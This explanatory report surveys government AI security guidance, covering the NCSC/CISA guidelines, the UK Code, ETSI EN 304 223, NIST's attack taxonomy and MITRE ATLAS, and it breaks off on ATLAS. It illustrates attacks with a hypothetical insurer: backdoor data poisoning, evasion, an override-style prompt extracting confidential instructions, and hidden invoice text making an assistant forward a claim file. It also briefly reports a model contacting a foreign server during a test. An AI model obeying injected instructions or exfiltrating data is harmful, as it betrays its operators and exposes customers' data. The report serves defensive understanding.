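# Government security guidance for AI systems: how the frameworks are built and what they leave out

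## What is government security guidance for AI, and who writes it?

Government security guidance for artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly voluntary advice from public bodies on how to protect AI systems from attack. National cyber security agencies write most of it, often jointly, for the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that run them. The best known example is the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with 21 other agencies in November 2023. CISA described the guidelines as applying to all types of AI system, not just the most advanced models, so the same short document is meant for both a bank with a fraud detector and a laboratory whose chatbot has millions of users.

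### Guidance, codes, standards and regulation

*Guidance*, in the strict sense, is advice from a public body that carries no penalty of its own for ignoring it. An agency can publish it on its own authority and revise it when threats change.

A *code of practice* is a set of numbered rules, usually issued by a government department or a regulator, often after a public consultation. Some codes are backed by law. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is not, although its wording can suggest otherwise. Like a technical standard, it uses "shall" in provisions that are requirements and "should" in those that are recommendations. But it defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so the word binds only organisations that choose to follow the Code. A firm that advertises its adherence but skips a "shall" provision is making a false claim to its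 customers.

A *technical standard* is a text agreed by committees of companies, public agencies and researchers at a standards body. Standards are voluntary by default, but buyers can require conformity in contracts and legislators can refer to standards in law. The UK government intended its Code to become a standard and planned to submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which has since published a standard on the same subject, EN 304 223.

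*Regulation* is law, and an organisation that ignores it risks fines or losing access to its market. For example, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make them resilient against attack. A provider that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the ceiling is lower for small firms).

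In practice, these categories overlap. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) has ten Minimum Cyber Security Standards, which it summarises in *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026). Although they are called standards, they come from a government agency rather than a standards committee. Government bodies under the mandate of the country's chief information security officer must implement them, and other agencies may choose to.

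Contracts and courts can also give voluntary advice force. The UK Code calls for due diligence when an organisation hires an outside AI provider, and recommends making sure the provider follows the Code too, so a supplier may first encounter the Code as a clause in a customer's contract. The trade outlet Insurance Business, in *Five Eyes warn AI is shrinking the window to act on cyber*, suggested that after a breach, courts or regulators might use published guidance to judge whether a firm had taken reasonable care. That is a forecast about New Zealand, not a report of a ruling, but it explains why lawyers and insurers read voluntary guidance.

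### Securing AI is not the same as defending against it

Agencies use the phrase "AI security" for two largely separate jobs: protecting AI systems from people who want to corrupt, deceive or steal them, and protecting everything else from people who use AI to attack faster. This report covers guidance on protecting AI systems.

New Zealand's advice of 4 June 2026 is about defending against attackers who use AI, rather than securing AI systems. NCSC-NZ wrote it for government bodies concerned that "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models available, will make known vulnerabilities and old, unpatched systems much easier to exploit. It recommends ordinary security measures, done properly: patching software, requiring a second proof of identity at login, giving each user only the access their work requires, keeping recoverable copies of data, and rehearsing the response to an incident.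 It also states that agencies do not need access to the most advanced models to stay protected. Nearly all of this advice would apply to an agency that doesn't use AI. The accompanying guide, *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, covers using AI for defence, such as scanning an agency's own systems for weaknesses, but the aim is still to protect the agency's network.

Later that month, the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) took the same position. In NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, they ask leaders to put "foundational cyber security practices and controls" first.

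Politicians tend not to distinguish between protecting ordinary software from AI and securing AI systems themselves. A letter of 17 November 2026 to the US director of national intelligence, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted, opens with a danger to ordinary software, AI's discovery of decades-old flaws in the PHP software behind millions of websites. The same list includes unauthorised AI agents inside bank customers' accounts, and a Chinese-developed model that tried to connect to a server in China during a security test. In those two cases, somebody has to secure the AI system itself or keep it out, and faster patching would do little to help.

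### The attacks that set AI apart

AI systems run on computers, so standard threats such as a stolen administrator password can harm them as much as other software. For that reason, the UK government presents its AI Code as an addendum to a more general code for software. The argument for extra guidance is that AI systems also have what Claire W, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, called "novel security vulnerabilities".

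The security problems specific to AI come from the way these systems work. A conventional program follows its source code, so an engineer who finds a flaw can usually point to the faulty line and correct it. A trained model's behaviour comes from its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training, and a flaw can't be traced to any single one of them. Language models are also difficult to secure because they receive both the owner's instructions and material from strangers as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which is which.

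Five kinds of attack recur in the literature, and an imaginary insurer can serve as the example victim for all of them. It has trained a model to spot faked photographs of car damage, and it runs a language-model assistant that answers customers and reads their letters.

*Data poisoning* is the corruption of training data to change how a model behaves. Suppose the insurer collects some of its training photographs from public websites. A fraudster posts several hundred pictures of staged damage, each labelled as genuine and showing the same small sticker on the bumper. The model may learn to treat the sticker as a sign of an honest claim. The UK government warns in its Code that developers are likely to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". Developers should therefore record the address of each page they copy and the date, so that they can check whether they used a source that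 is later reported as poisoned.

An *evasion* attack alters the model's input, not its training. The fraudster changes the pixels of one forged photograph, too slightly for a claims handler to notice, until the detector accepts it as genuine.

In a *prompt injection*, a language model treats text it has received as an instruction to follow. In the direct form, a customer types into the chat window that the assistant should disregard its earlier rules and print its confidential instructions, and it does. In the indirect form, the text arrives inside a document, an email or a web page. For example, a claimant sends a repair invoice with a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the claim file to an outside address. When an employee who cannot see that line asks for a summary of the invoice, the assistant sends the file. The harm depends largely on what the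 assistant has permission to do, so the UK Code limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires.

*Model theft* can happen when an intruder copies the file of weights from a server. It can also happen through queries, as when a competitor sends the insurer's detector a few hundred thousand photographs, records every answer, and trains its own model to give the same ones. The UK Code offers a limit on how fast any one customer can query the model as an example of a suitable control. Such a limit makes theft through queries slower and more expensive but does not rule it out.

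In *extraction of training data*, the attacker tries to recover the data the model learned from. If the insurer tuned its assistant on old correspondence, a stranger who types the opening of a standard letter about an injury claim may get back a real customer's name and diagnosis. The UK Code also names two related attacks. In *membership inference*, the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data, which is still damaging if the data came from, say, a cancer clinic. In *model inversion*, the attacker reconstructs features of the data from the model's outputs.

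In one provision of the Code, the UK government asks organisations to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after they have applied their controls.

### Who writes the advice

National agencies and standards bodies write security guidance for AI. The agencies give advice, and the standards bodies turn agreed practice into standards that a product or organisation can conform to.

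| Body | Where | Part in AI security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK | Technical advice; led the 2023 guidelines with CISA |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | UK | Consulted on and issued the 2025 Code |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US | Advice for operators of critical infrastructure; joint guidance |
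| National Security Agency (NSA) | US | Joint guidance, including the 2025 advice on AI data |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US | Voluntary frameworks, guidelines and test methods |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australia | Joint guidance through its Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canada | Joint guidance |
| NCSC-NZ | New Zealand | Joint guidance; minimum standards for government bodies |
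| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Germany | National advice; co-signed the 2023 guidelines |
| National cyber security agency (ANSSI) | France | National advice; co-signed the 2023 guidelines |
| EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) | EU | Advice to member states and industry |
| Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Singapore | National guidelines with a companion guide |
| ETSI | Europe | Standards, including EN 304 223 |
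| ISO and IEC | International | Joint international standards on AI and on information security |
| CEN and CENELEC | Europe | European standards in support of the AI Act |

These bodies openly copy a good deal from one another. NCSC-NZ adapted its June 2026 advice from an Australian policy advisory and thanked the Australians, and the UK Code lists earlier work by NIST, ENISA, ASD and others at the head of each principle. Agreement between two national documents is therefore weak evidence that their experts reached the same view independently.

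Several names in the table have changed recently. In July 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham merged DSIT, which had issued the Code, with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026).

The American changes are more confusing because they affect the terminology. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. The new federal documents use the term to mean AI, although "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities elsewhere. Some agencies had still not switched in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so a reader looking for American guidance now has to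 search for both terms.

NIST's specialist AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks include writing guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helping industry with voluntary standards, and testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which gives it an interest in how far other countries turn advice into law. A March 2026 presentation showed NIST's AI work divided between the centre and the older Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2026). The NSA's AI security unit is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

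CISA has kept its name, but its standing is less certain. It had no visible part in the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) found the agency still absent from public discussion of the group a month later. Experts told Geller that the force could struggle with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA still publishes guidance, including a joint document with NIST and the NSA that same October. Under the division of labour requested in the Senate letter of November, which is close to the traditional one, NIST would write guidance and standards (in this case for defensive AI tools) and CISA would get operators to adopt them.

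### From 2022 to late 2026

The main documents, by date:

- August 2022: the NCSC's *Principles for the Security of Machine Learning*
- January 2023: NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*
- November 2023: *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from the NCSC, CISA and partners
- January 2024: *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from ASD and partners
- October 2024: the Singapore CSA's *Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*
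- January 2025: the UK Code of Practice
- May 2025: *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and partners
- December 2025: NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile
- Turn of 2026: ETSI's EN 304 223
- May 2026: *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which NCSC-NZ wrote with ASD, CISA, the NSA and the Canadian and British centres ("agentic" systems take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal)
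- By August 2026: interim advice on agentic AI from the NCSC, which Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reported
- By September 2026: ASD's guidance on agentic AI "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools
- October 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026)

### What a pillar is

The guidance documents group their advice under a few top-level headings to make it easier to use. These headings are informally called *pillars*, though the documents themselves speak of areas, phases or functions. The 2023 guidelines have four: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The UK Code has five because it adds a phase for the end of a system's life. It divides its pillars into 13 principles, and the principles into numbered provisions. For example, provision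 8.2.1, which advises recording where training data came from, falls under the principle "Document your data, models and prompts" in the secure development pillar.

Drafters organize a framework's advice in one of three ways. A *lifecycle-based framework* arranges it by stage, from design through development, deployment and maintenance to end of life. A *threat-based framework* starts from what attackers do, or what can go wrong, and gives mitigations for each. A *control-based framework* arranges advice by safeguard or security function, such as access control, logging or recovery.

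How a document is organised determines where a reader will find a given measure. For example, a limit on how fast a customer can query a model might appear under model theft in a threat-based document and under access control in a control-based one. The UK Code, which follows the lifecycle, puts it under secure development, although most of the queries it limits will arrive after the system has gone live.

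## How does guidance organised by lifecycle stage work?

The UK Code, the European standard and Ireland's public sector guidelines all arrange their advice by stage, and all derive from NCSC and CISA's joint *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023). The agencies based the stages closely on two existing guides to ordinary software development, one from the NCSC and one from NIST, so a team that already reviews designs, tests releases and ships patches can add the AI work at its existing checkpoints.

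### The 2023 joint guidelines

There are 17 guidelines in four stages:

- Secure design has four: make staff aware of the threats, design for security as well as performance, model the threats to the system, and weigh security when choosing a model.
- Secure development has four: secure the supply chain, keep track of assets and protect them, document data, models and prompts, and manage technical debt (the shortcuts engineers take to ship sooner and have to repair later).
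- Secure deployment has five: secure the infrastructure, protect the model continuously, prepare for incidents, release responsibly, and make safe use easy for users.
- Secure operation and maintenance has four: monitor the system's behaviour, monitor its inputs, handle updates securely, and share lessons learned.

Under each heading the agencies describe a well-run organisation. "You document" the life of your models and datasets, "you monitor and log inputs", and you can return to a known good state after a compromise. Readers look for differences between this description and their own organisation. The format is easy to read, and it lets the agencies avoid ordering a small firm and a large laboratory to do identical things. But the guidance sets hardly any minimums or deadlines. One passage describes the organisation as "confident" that AI is the right tool for the task, which a manager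 can report but an outsider can't really check.

The guidelines vary a lot in detail, and the one on protecting the model is among the more technical. The agencies recommend standard security practice to protect the weights from theft, and controls on the query interface to detect and block attempts to extract confidential information. For very sensitive data they also mention differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result, but they warn that guarantees this strong can be difficult or expensive to apply. The guideline on incidents mostly covers plans and training, though the agencies also say customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge.

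### Who answers for the security of users

The 2023 agencies also took a position on who should carry the risk. They define a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *user* supplies inputs and receives outputs. This division is simple with two parties, but most supply chains have more. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software company builds a claims assistant on top of it, and the insurer from the earlier examples puts that assistant on its website. The software company is a user of the model and a provider of the assistant. The insurer is also a provider if it offers the assistant under its own name.

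The agencies say providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain. This is because users, including companies that build on somebody else's component, usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks themselves. For example, the insurer cannot inspect the laboratory's training data, and would probably lack the expertise to assess it.

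The laboratory first builds in security controls wherever it can. Where it leaves a setting to the customer, it makes the most secure option the default. If a risk remains that it can't remove, it tells the software company what risk that company and its customers are accepting and how to use the model securely. The software company then owes the same to the insurer.

The rule is weakest at its last step. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so much of the provider's duty for that attack is to tell people about it. A laboratory that documents the weakness thoroughly and leaves the insurer to deal with it has done what the agencies ask. Still, the 17 outside organisations that contributed to the guidelines include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so several of the companies at the top of the chain helped with a document that gives them the responsibility.

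### From description to requirement

The UK government turned this material into a draft code with 12 principles and asked for views on it between May and August 2024. It received 123 responses, which it summarised in *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of those who answered the question, 80% backed the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

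Respondents were much less positive about the level of detail. Only 45% thought the draft gave organisations enough detail to improve their security, 32% thought it did not, and the rest didn't know. Even among those who answered yes and explained why, the most common comment was a request for more detail. The government wrongly described the 45% as a majority. It decided against adding sub-provisions because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive, and instead commissioned a separate implementation guide from the technology company Kainos.

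Officials also revised the draft provision by provision. They strengthened the provision on giving end-users guidance on the system from "should" to "shall", and weakened the one on being able to restore a known good state from "shall" to "should". They removed fixed time periods for staff training. They also reduced four provisions on testing to two, because some respondents found them too prescriptive and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Finally, they added a thirteenth principle, on the end of a system's life.

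The government seems to have accidentally left one change out of the Code. According to its response, provision 3.4, on continuously monitoring and reviewing infrastructure, became a "shall", but the Code it published the same day has "should". ETSI later kept "should".

The advice on cryptographic hashes is an example of how hardening changed the guidance. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. If a laboratory publishes the hash of its weights, the insurer can compute the hash of its downloaded copy and compare it with the published one. In 2023 the agencies described an organisation that shares hashes or digital signatures of its model files and datasets as soon as it has trained the model. In the UK Code this became provision 8.1.2, under which developers "shall release cryptographic hashes"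 for model components that they make available to others.

So the advice became stronger but narrower. It no longer covers datasets, timing or signatures. Dropping signatures matters because an intruder who can replace a model on a download server can often replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature is harder to forge, since the intruder would also need the developer's secret key.

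The Code omits other parts of the 2023 text. It has no principle on technical debt and no provision about free audit logs. More surprisingly, it does not require secure default settings, which the 2023 agencies had treated as central to their approach. The Code is an addendum to a general code for software, where a reader might expect to find such a rule. The same omission in the European standard cannot be explained this way, because ETSI lists no other document as necessary for applying it.

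ETSI published the first version of its standard as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It had 13 principles and 72 provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. An ETSI committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard needs a vote of the national standards organisations. The text passed that vote and became EN 304 223, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

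All this raised the standing of the text but barely changed its wording. ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same 72 provisions as the UK Code, nearly word for word. Its definition of end-users still refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British original. ETSI added notes that relate the standard's roles to those in the EU AI Act. It also added a few cross-references, one of which directs readers to the principle on infrastructure for provisions on open source that it doesn't contain.

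The UK government had promised to update its own Code to mirror the standard. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the update was due "soon", but on 19 May 2026 the web page for the government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) showed no change since 31 January 2025. For a British company, the Code and the standard differ mostly in numbering (provision 8.2.1 of the Code is 5.2.4-2.1 in the standard), but this can cause problems when a contract cites one document and the supplier works from the other.

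### Inside EN 304 223

Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall" and 23 contain only "should". Four of the 49 contain both words. For example, an organisation that hires an external provider *shall* assess the provider and *should* ensure that the provider follows the standard.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
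| Secure development | 5 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Nearly four fifths of the provisions come before deployment. This is partly because rules that apply for as long as the system runs, such as those on access control and incident plans, are listed under development. But the maintenance provisions are also weaker, and maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. For example, the only requirement in principle 12, on monitoring, is that system operators log what the system and its users do. Analysing the logs is only recommended, so an operator could meet the requirement without reading them.

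ETSI assigns the duties to three main roles. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system. *System operators* deploy and run it. *Data custodians* control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The insurer holds all three for the fraud detector it trained on its own photographs. For the assistant, it is a system operator, and it is also a developer if it fine-tunes the underlying model on its old letters, because fine-tuning adapts the model.

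ETSI mostly treats two further groups, end-users and "affected entities", as people to inform and protect. Its definition of affected entities covers people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect. Taken literally, this means a driver whose claim fails because the detector misjudged a photograph belongs to neither group, since the driver did not use the detector but was directly affected by it. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the UK government created the group after respondents complained that "end-user" left people out.

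Here is a complete principle, in which all six entries are requirements. In the standard's numbering, 5.2 is the development phase, 5.2.3 is the third principle in that phase, 5.2.3-2 is a provision and 5.2.3-2.1 is a sub-provision.

Principle 7, "Secure the supply chain" (5.2.3), applies primarily to system operators, developers and data custodians. Its references are CISA on software bills of materials (lists of the components in a piece of software), the AI Exchange of the security non-profit OWASP, the 2023 joint guidelines, and ASD's introduction to AI.

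- 5.2.3-1: Developers and system operators use secure supply chain processes when they develop AI models and systems.
- 5.2.3-2: A system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component can justify the choice in writing, for instance because nobody else supplied one.
  - 5.2.3-2.1: In that case, developers and system operators assess the risk and have controls to reduce it.
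  - 5.2.3-2.2: The system operator shares the written justification with end-users in an accessible way.
- 5.2.3-3: Developers and system operators run evaluations again on any released model they intend to use.
- 5.2.3-4: System operators tell end-users before they update a model.

If the insurer downloads a free model for its assistant and the only documentation is a half-page description, it may still use the model. But it has to write down why, assess the risk, put some protection around the model, repeat the published evaluations, and show its reasons to the people who use the assistant. Companies may be reluctant to tell customers that they chose a poorly documented model. The heading also names data custodians, but none of the six entries includes a task for them.

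Principle 7 also differs from the 2023 rule on responsibility. The agencies made providers responsible for security because the companies that build on their components can't evaluate them properly. ETSI requires those same companies to repeat the evaluations, and under principle 9 system operators must test before deployment "with support from Developers". Provision 5.1.3-2 keeps the upstream duty to pass on warnings, but there is no general provision making providers responsible for the security of those downstream.

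### Ireland and Malaysia

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), adapts the standard for government bodies. It keeps the five phases, reduces the 13 principles to seven, and turns the provisions into nearly eighty questions, such as whether the organisation has tested a way to switch the system off if it behaves unexpectedly. The guidelines are advisory, and NCSC-IE wrote them so that a small public body without an AI security specialist could use them. Anyone who needs to show formal conformity is referred back to the ETSI documents, which include a specification for assessing it.

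NCSC-IE moved its account of the threats into a companion document, *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), and tells readers to start there. That is sensible, but it's also an admission that a manager can't learn what to worry about from a list of stages alone.

The most useful part of the Irish guidelines is a pair of worked scenarios. In one, a department of about 500 people buys a browser-based writing assistant for its staff. In the other, a large department builds its own public chatbot on an open-source model. The same seven principles apply to both, but the builder has much more to do. It has to model attacks on everything from the public website to the stored model weights, and it separates the public part of the system from the internal part so that a break-in at one does not reach the other. The buyer mostly writes a policy, checks the vendor's certificates and trains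 its staff.

Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) introduced its *AI Systems Cyber Security Framework* in the summer of 2026. The framework covers the development, deployment, operation and retirement of AI systems in the public and private sectors. In April, the agency's chief executive, Megat Zuhairy Megat Tajuddin, had described the coming guidelines as a reference that would not be mandatory "for the time being", according to *AI Security Guidelines Expected in July 2026*, a note by the Malaysian law firm Skrine.

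By July the chief executive was mostly talking about AI agents. The Star's *Risk-based approach vital in ensuring digital safety* (2026) reports that the risks grow when an agent has a lot of autonomy, powerful privileges, connections to other services and little human oversight. These are properties of a running system rather than stages of a project, and a team can change most of them at any time by giving the agent one more permission. Singapore had already dealt with the same problem in June 2026, when its Cyber Security Agency issued a supplement on agents to its 2024 lifecycle guidelines, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners reported in *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026).

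### What the stages are good for

Organising guidance by lifecycle stage is attractive mainly because it matches how engineers already divide their work. A project manager can take the design provisions to the design review and the testing provisions to the release meeting. Getting the guidance at the right stage matters because some decisions are very hard to reverse. For example, leaving confidential letters out of the training data is much easier than removing them from the model's weights later.

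The 2023 agencies argued that early investment prevents costly redesigns. This argument is reasonable and familiar in software engineering, but neither the agencies nor the UK government quantified it for AI. When the government asked organisations whether the Code would have financial implications for them, 62% of the 65 that answered said yes, but very few supplied any data.

Organising guidance by stage also draws attention to work that people tend to forget, such as decommissioning. The 2023 guidelines mention it only in passing, under technical debt. When the UK government made end of life a separate phase, someone had to decide what it should cover. The Irish guidelines now include questions about deleting model weights and stored prompts, revoking the system's passwords and access keys, and getting written confirmation that suppliers have deleted their copies.

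Nearly every provision in the ETSI standard also names the party that has to act, so the insurer and its software supplier can go through it together and mark who does what. This is less helpful for the 27 of 72 provisions where ETSI gives the same duty to both developers and system operators. Both must have an incident management plan, for example, but the standard doesn't specify who leads when an attack on the insurer's assistant exploits the supplier's code. NCSC-IE handles this better, because it asks whether the two sides have agreed a joint plan with named contacts and escalation points.

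### Where the stages cause trouble

International frameworks do not agree on which stages make up the AI lifecycle, as the UK government acknowledges in its Code, and the same measure appears under different stages in different documents.

| Measure | NCSC and CISA, 2023 | ETSI, 2025 | NCSC-IE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling threats | Design | Design | Development |
| Keeping development systems separate | Deployment | Development | Development and deployment |
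| Security testing before release | Deployment | Development | Deployment |
| Planning for incidents | Deployment | Development | Deployment and maintenance |
| Telling users about limitations | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |

This matters little to someone who reads a whole document, but more to a company that has to show compliance with two of them or that gives each team only the chapter that appears to cover its work.

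A bigger problem is that attacks span more than one stage. The poisoned photographs trained the insurer's detector to accept a false claim when the car had a sticker on its bumper. If somebody reports a year after launch that the website they came from was full of fakes, the relevant provisions of EN 304 223 are spread across three phases. The insurer must analyse the threats to its detector, and should include poisoning among them (design). It must check and clean its data, and record where the public data came from (development). It should analyse its logs for strange behaviour (maintenance), and it should be able to restore a known good state (development again).

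That last measure doesn't help if the model was poisoned from its first version, because there is no good state to go back to. The insurer needs to find the bad photographs, remove them, retrain the model and review the claims it paid in the meantime. No ETSI provision sets out this sequence. The closest are the general duties to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when updates aren't possible.

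An organisation that buys a finished AI product sees itself as being at the deployment stage, so it will naturally start reading the ETSI standard there. That stage has five provisions, all about communicating with users and supporting them after an incident, and none covers access control, permissions or testing. The standard assigns duties to system operators by name in 43 provisions, and 31 of those are under design or development. A buyer that skips these stages because it thinks they belong to the vendor misses most of its own obligations.

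NCSC-IE partly solves this by putting its procurement questions in the design phase, so a buyer's "design" is mostly choosing a product and setting the contract terms. For the 500-person department in the scenario, the development phase then shrinks to a shared threat model, some upload restrictions where the platform allows them, and a one-page record of the settings. Later, the department checks every month that no update has restored the vendor's right to train on the department's data.

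The department can't change how the assistant reads a document. The Irish guidance warns that the model processes everything in an uploaded file, including hidden text, and that files from outside may carry an indirect prompt injection. Its remedy is to instruct staff to upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected. But an employee who inspects an invoice with white text on a white background will see nothing wrong. The vendor could remove hidden text, or show it to the employee before the model reads it, and under the 2023 rule on providers that would have been the vendor's job.

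## How does guidance organised by threat work?

With threat-based guidance, readers first work out who might attack their system, what those people want and what they can reach, and then choose safeguards. Security engineers call this *threat modelling*. The lifecycle documents include it as one task among many, but leave most of the detail about threats to other publications. Two of the best known are NIST's taxonomy of attacks and ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. In 2026 six national agencies also organised their joint advice on AI agents partly by threat.

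### Threat modelling, step by step

To defend against the poisoned photographs in the earlier examples, the insurer begins by describing the attacker, a fraudster who wants the detector to accept false claims. The fraudster can post pictures on public websites that the insurer copies for training, and can later send in a photograph with a claim, but has no inside knowledge of the model.

The insurer then looks for a known attack that fits. Someone who can influence both the training data and the later input can plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave normally until a particular mark appears in its input, in this case the sticker on the bumper. NIST calls this class of attack backdoor poisoning and lists what an attacker needs to carry it out.

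Each of those needs suggests a safeguard. The insurer could stop copying photographs from sites where anyone can post. That would cut off the fraudster's access to the training data, but the detector would have less to learn from. Alternatively, the insurer could keep the photographs and have its own staff decide which ones are genuine, instead of trusting the labels that came with them.

Finally, the insurer writes down what its safeguards won't stop. Relabelling works against a fraudster who has to mislabel the pictures, but NIST also lists "clean-label" backdoors, in which the attacker has no control over the labels. So the insurer still needs some other protection, although relabelling makes the attack harder. It would not have learned this from a provision that only required it to check its training data.

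### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks along five axes:

- the type of system, which is either *predictive AI* that sorts or scores things (like the fraud detector) or *generative AI* that produces text, images or other content (like the assistant)
- the stage at which the attack happens, mainly training or deployment
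- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over some of the training data or the ability to send queries
- the attacker's knowledge of the system

NIST publishes the taxonomy as AI 100-2. Its six authors include researchers from the American and British governments' AI institutes, Northeastern University and Cisco.

The index groups attacks mostly by goal. These are some of the main classes:

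| Goal | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: stop others from using the system | Data poisoning; inputs that waste time or energy | Data poisoning; prompt injection |
| Integrity: make the system produce what the attacker wants | Evasion; backdoor poisoning | Prompt injection; backdoor poisoning |
| Privacy: obtain restricted information | Membership inference; model extraction | Prompt injection; data extraction |
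| Misuse: get round limits on what the model will do | None | Prompt injection |

Misuse appears only under generative AI. Developers try to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks, and some users try to get round those protections. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which is a little out of place because the heading describes a route into the system rather than a goal.

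For predictive AI, you can often tell the goal of an attack from its name. An evasion attack is an attack on integrity, and membership inference is an attack on privacy. Prompt injection, however, can serve all four goals. Hidden text in a repair invoice could make the insurer's assistant send a claim file to a stranger, which is a privacy problem, or misreport the repair bill, which is an integrity problem. Blocking messages to outside addresses would prevent the first but not the second. A risk register that lists prompt injection only as "mitigated" would therefore be misleading.

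The knowledge axis matters most for testing. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. *Grey-box* attacks are in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but they recommend analysing white-box attacks as well to see how a system copes with the worst case, including attackers who know which defences are in place. If the insurer tests its detector only against people who are unaware of its defences, it will probably overestimate how well those defences work.

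Each class also has a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, so organisations can check that they mean the same attack. Anyone copying the codes should know that in June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues, which it plans to correct in a future revision.

### What NIST says about defences

Vassilev and colleagues describe many advances in defence as "empirical and limited in nature". Developers adopt a measure because it appears to work, but a new kind of attack may defeat it. Some cryptography has been mathematically proven secure under stated conditions, but the widely used machine learning algorithms have no equivalent proof. Researchers have begun to prove limits on how well some common defences can work.

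Some privacy defences cover only part of the problem. Cryptographic methods can keep the insurer's old letters confidential while a model trains on them, but once the model is running, a customer who sends it the right queries may still extract information about those letters.

The taxonomy also has deliberate limits. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. It leaves conventional attacks on computers to other taxonomies, so it covers a competitor who reconstructs a model through queries but mostly excludes an intruder who copies the model's weights from a server. It also excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. It isn't presented as a complete list of known attacks, which would be difficult to compile in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

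### MITRE ATLAS

NIST classifies attacks, while ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) records the steps attackers take. ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, and took its present name in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyber attacks.

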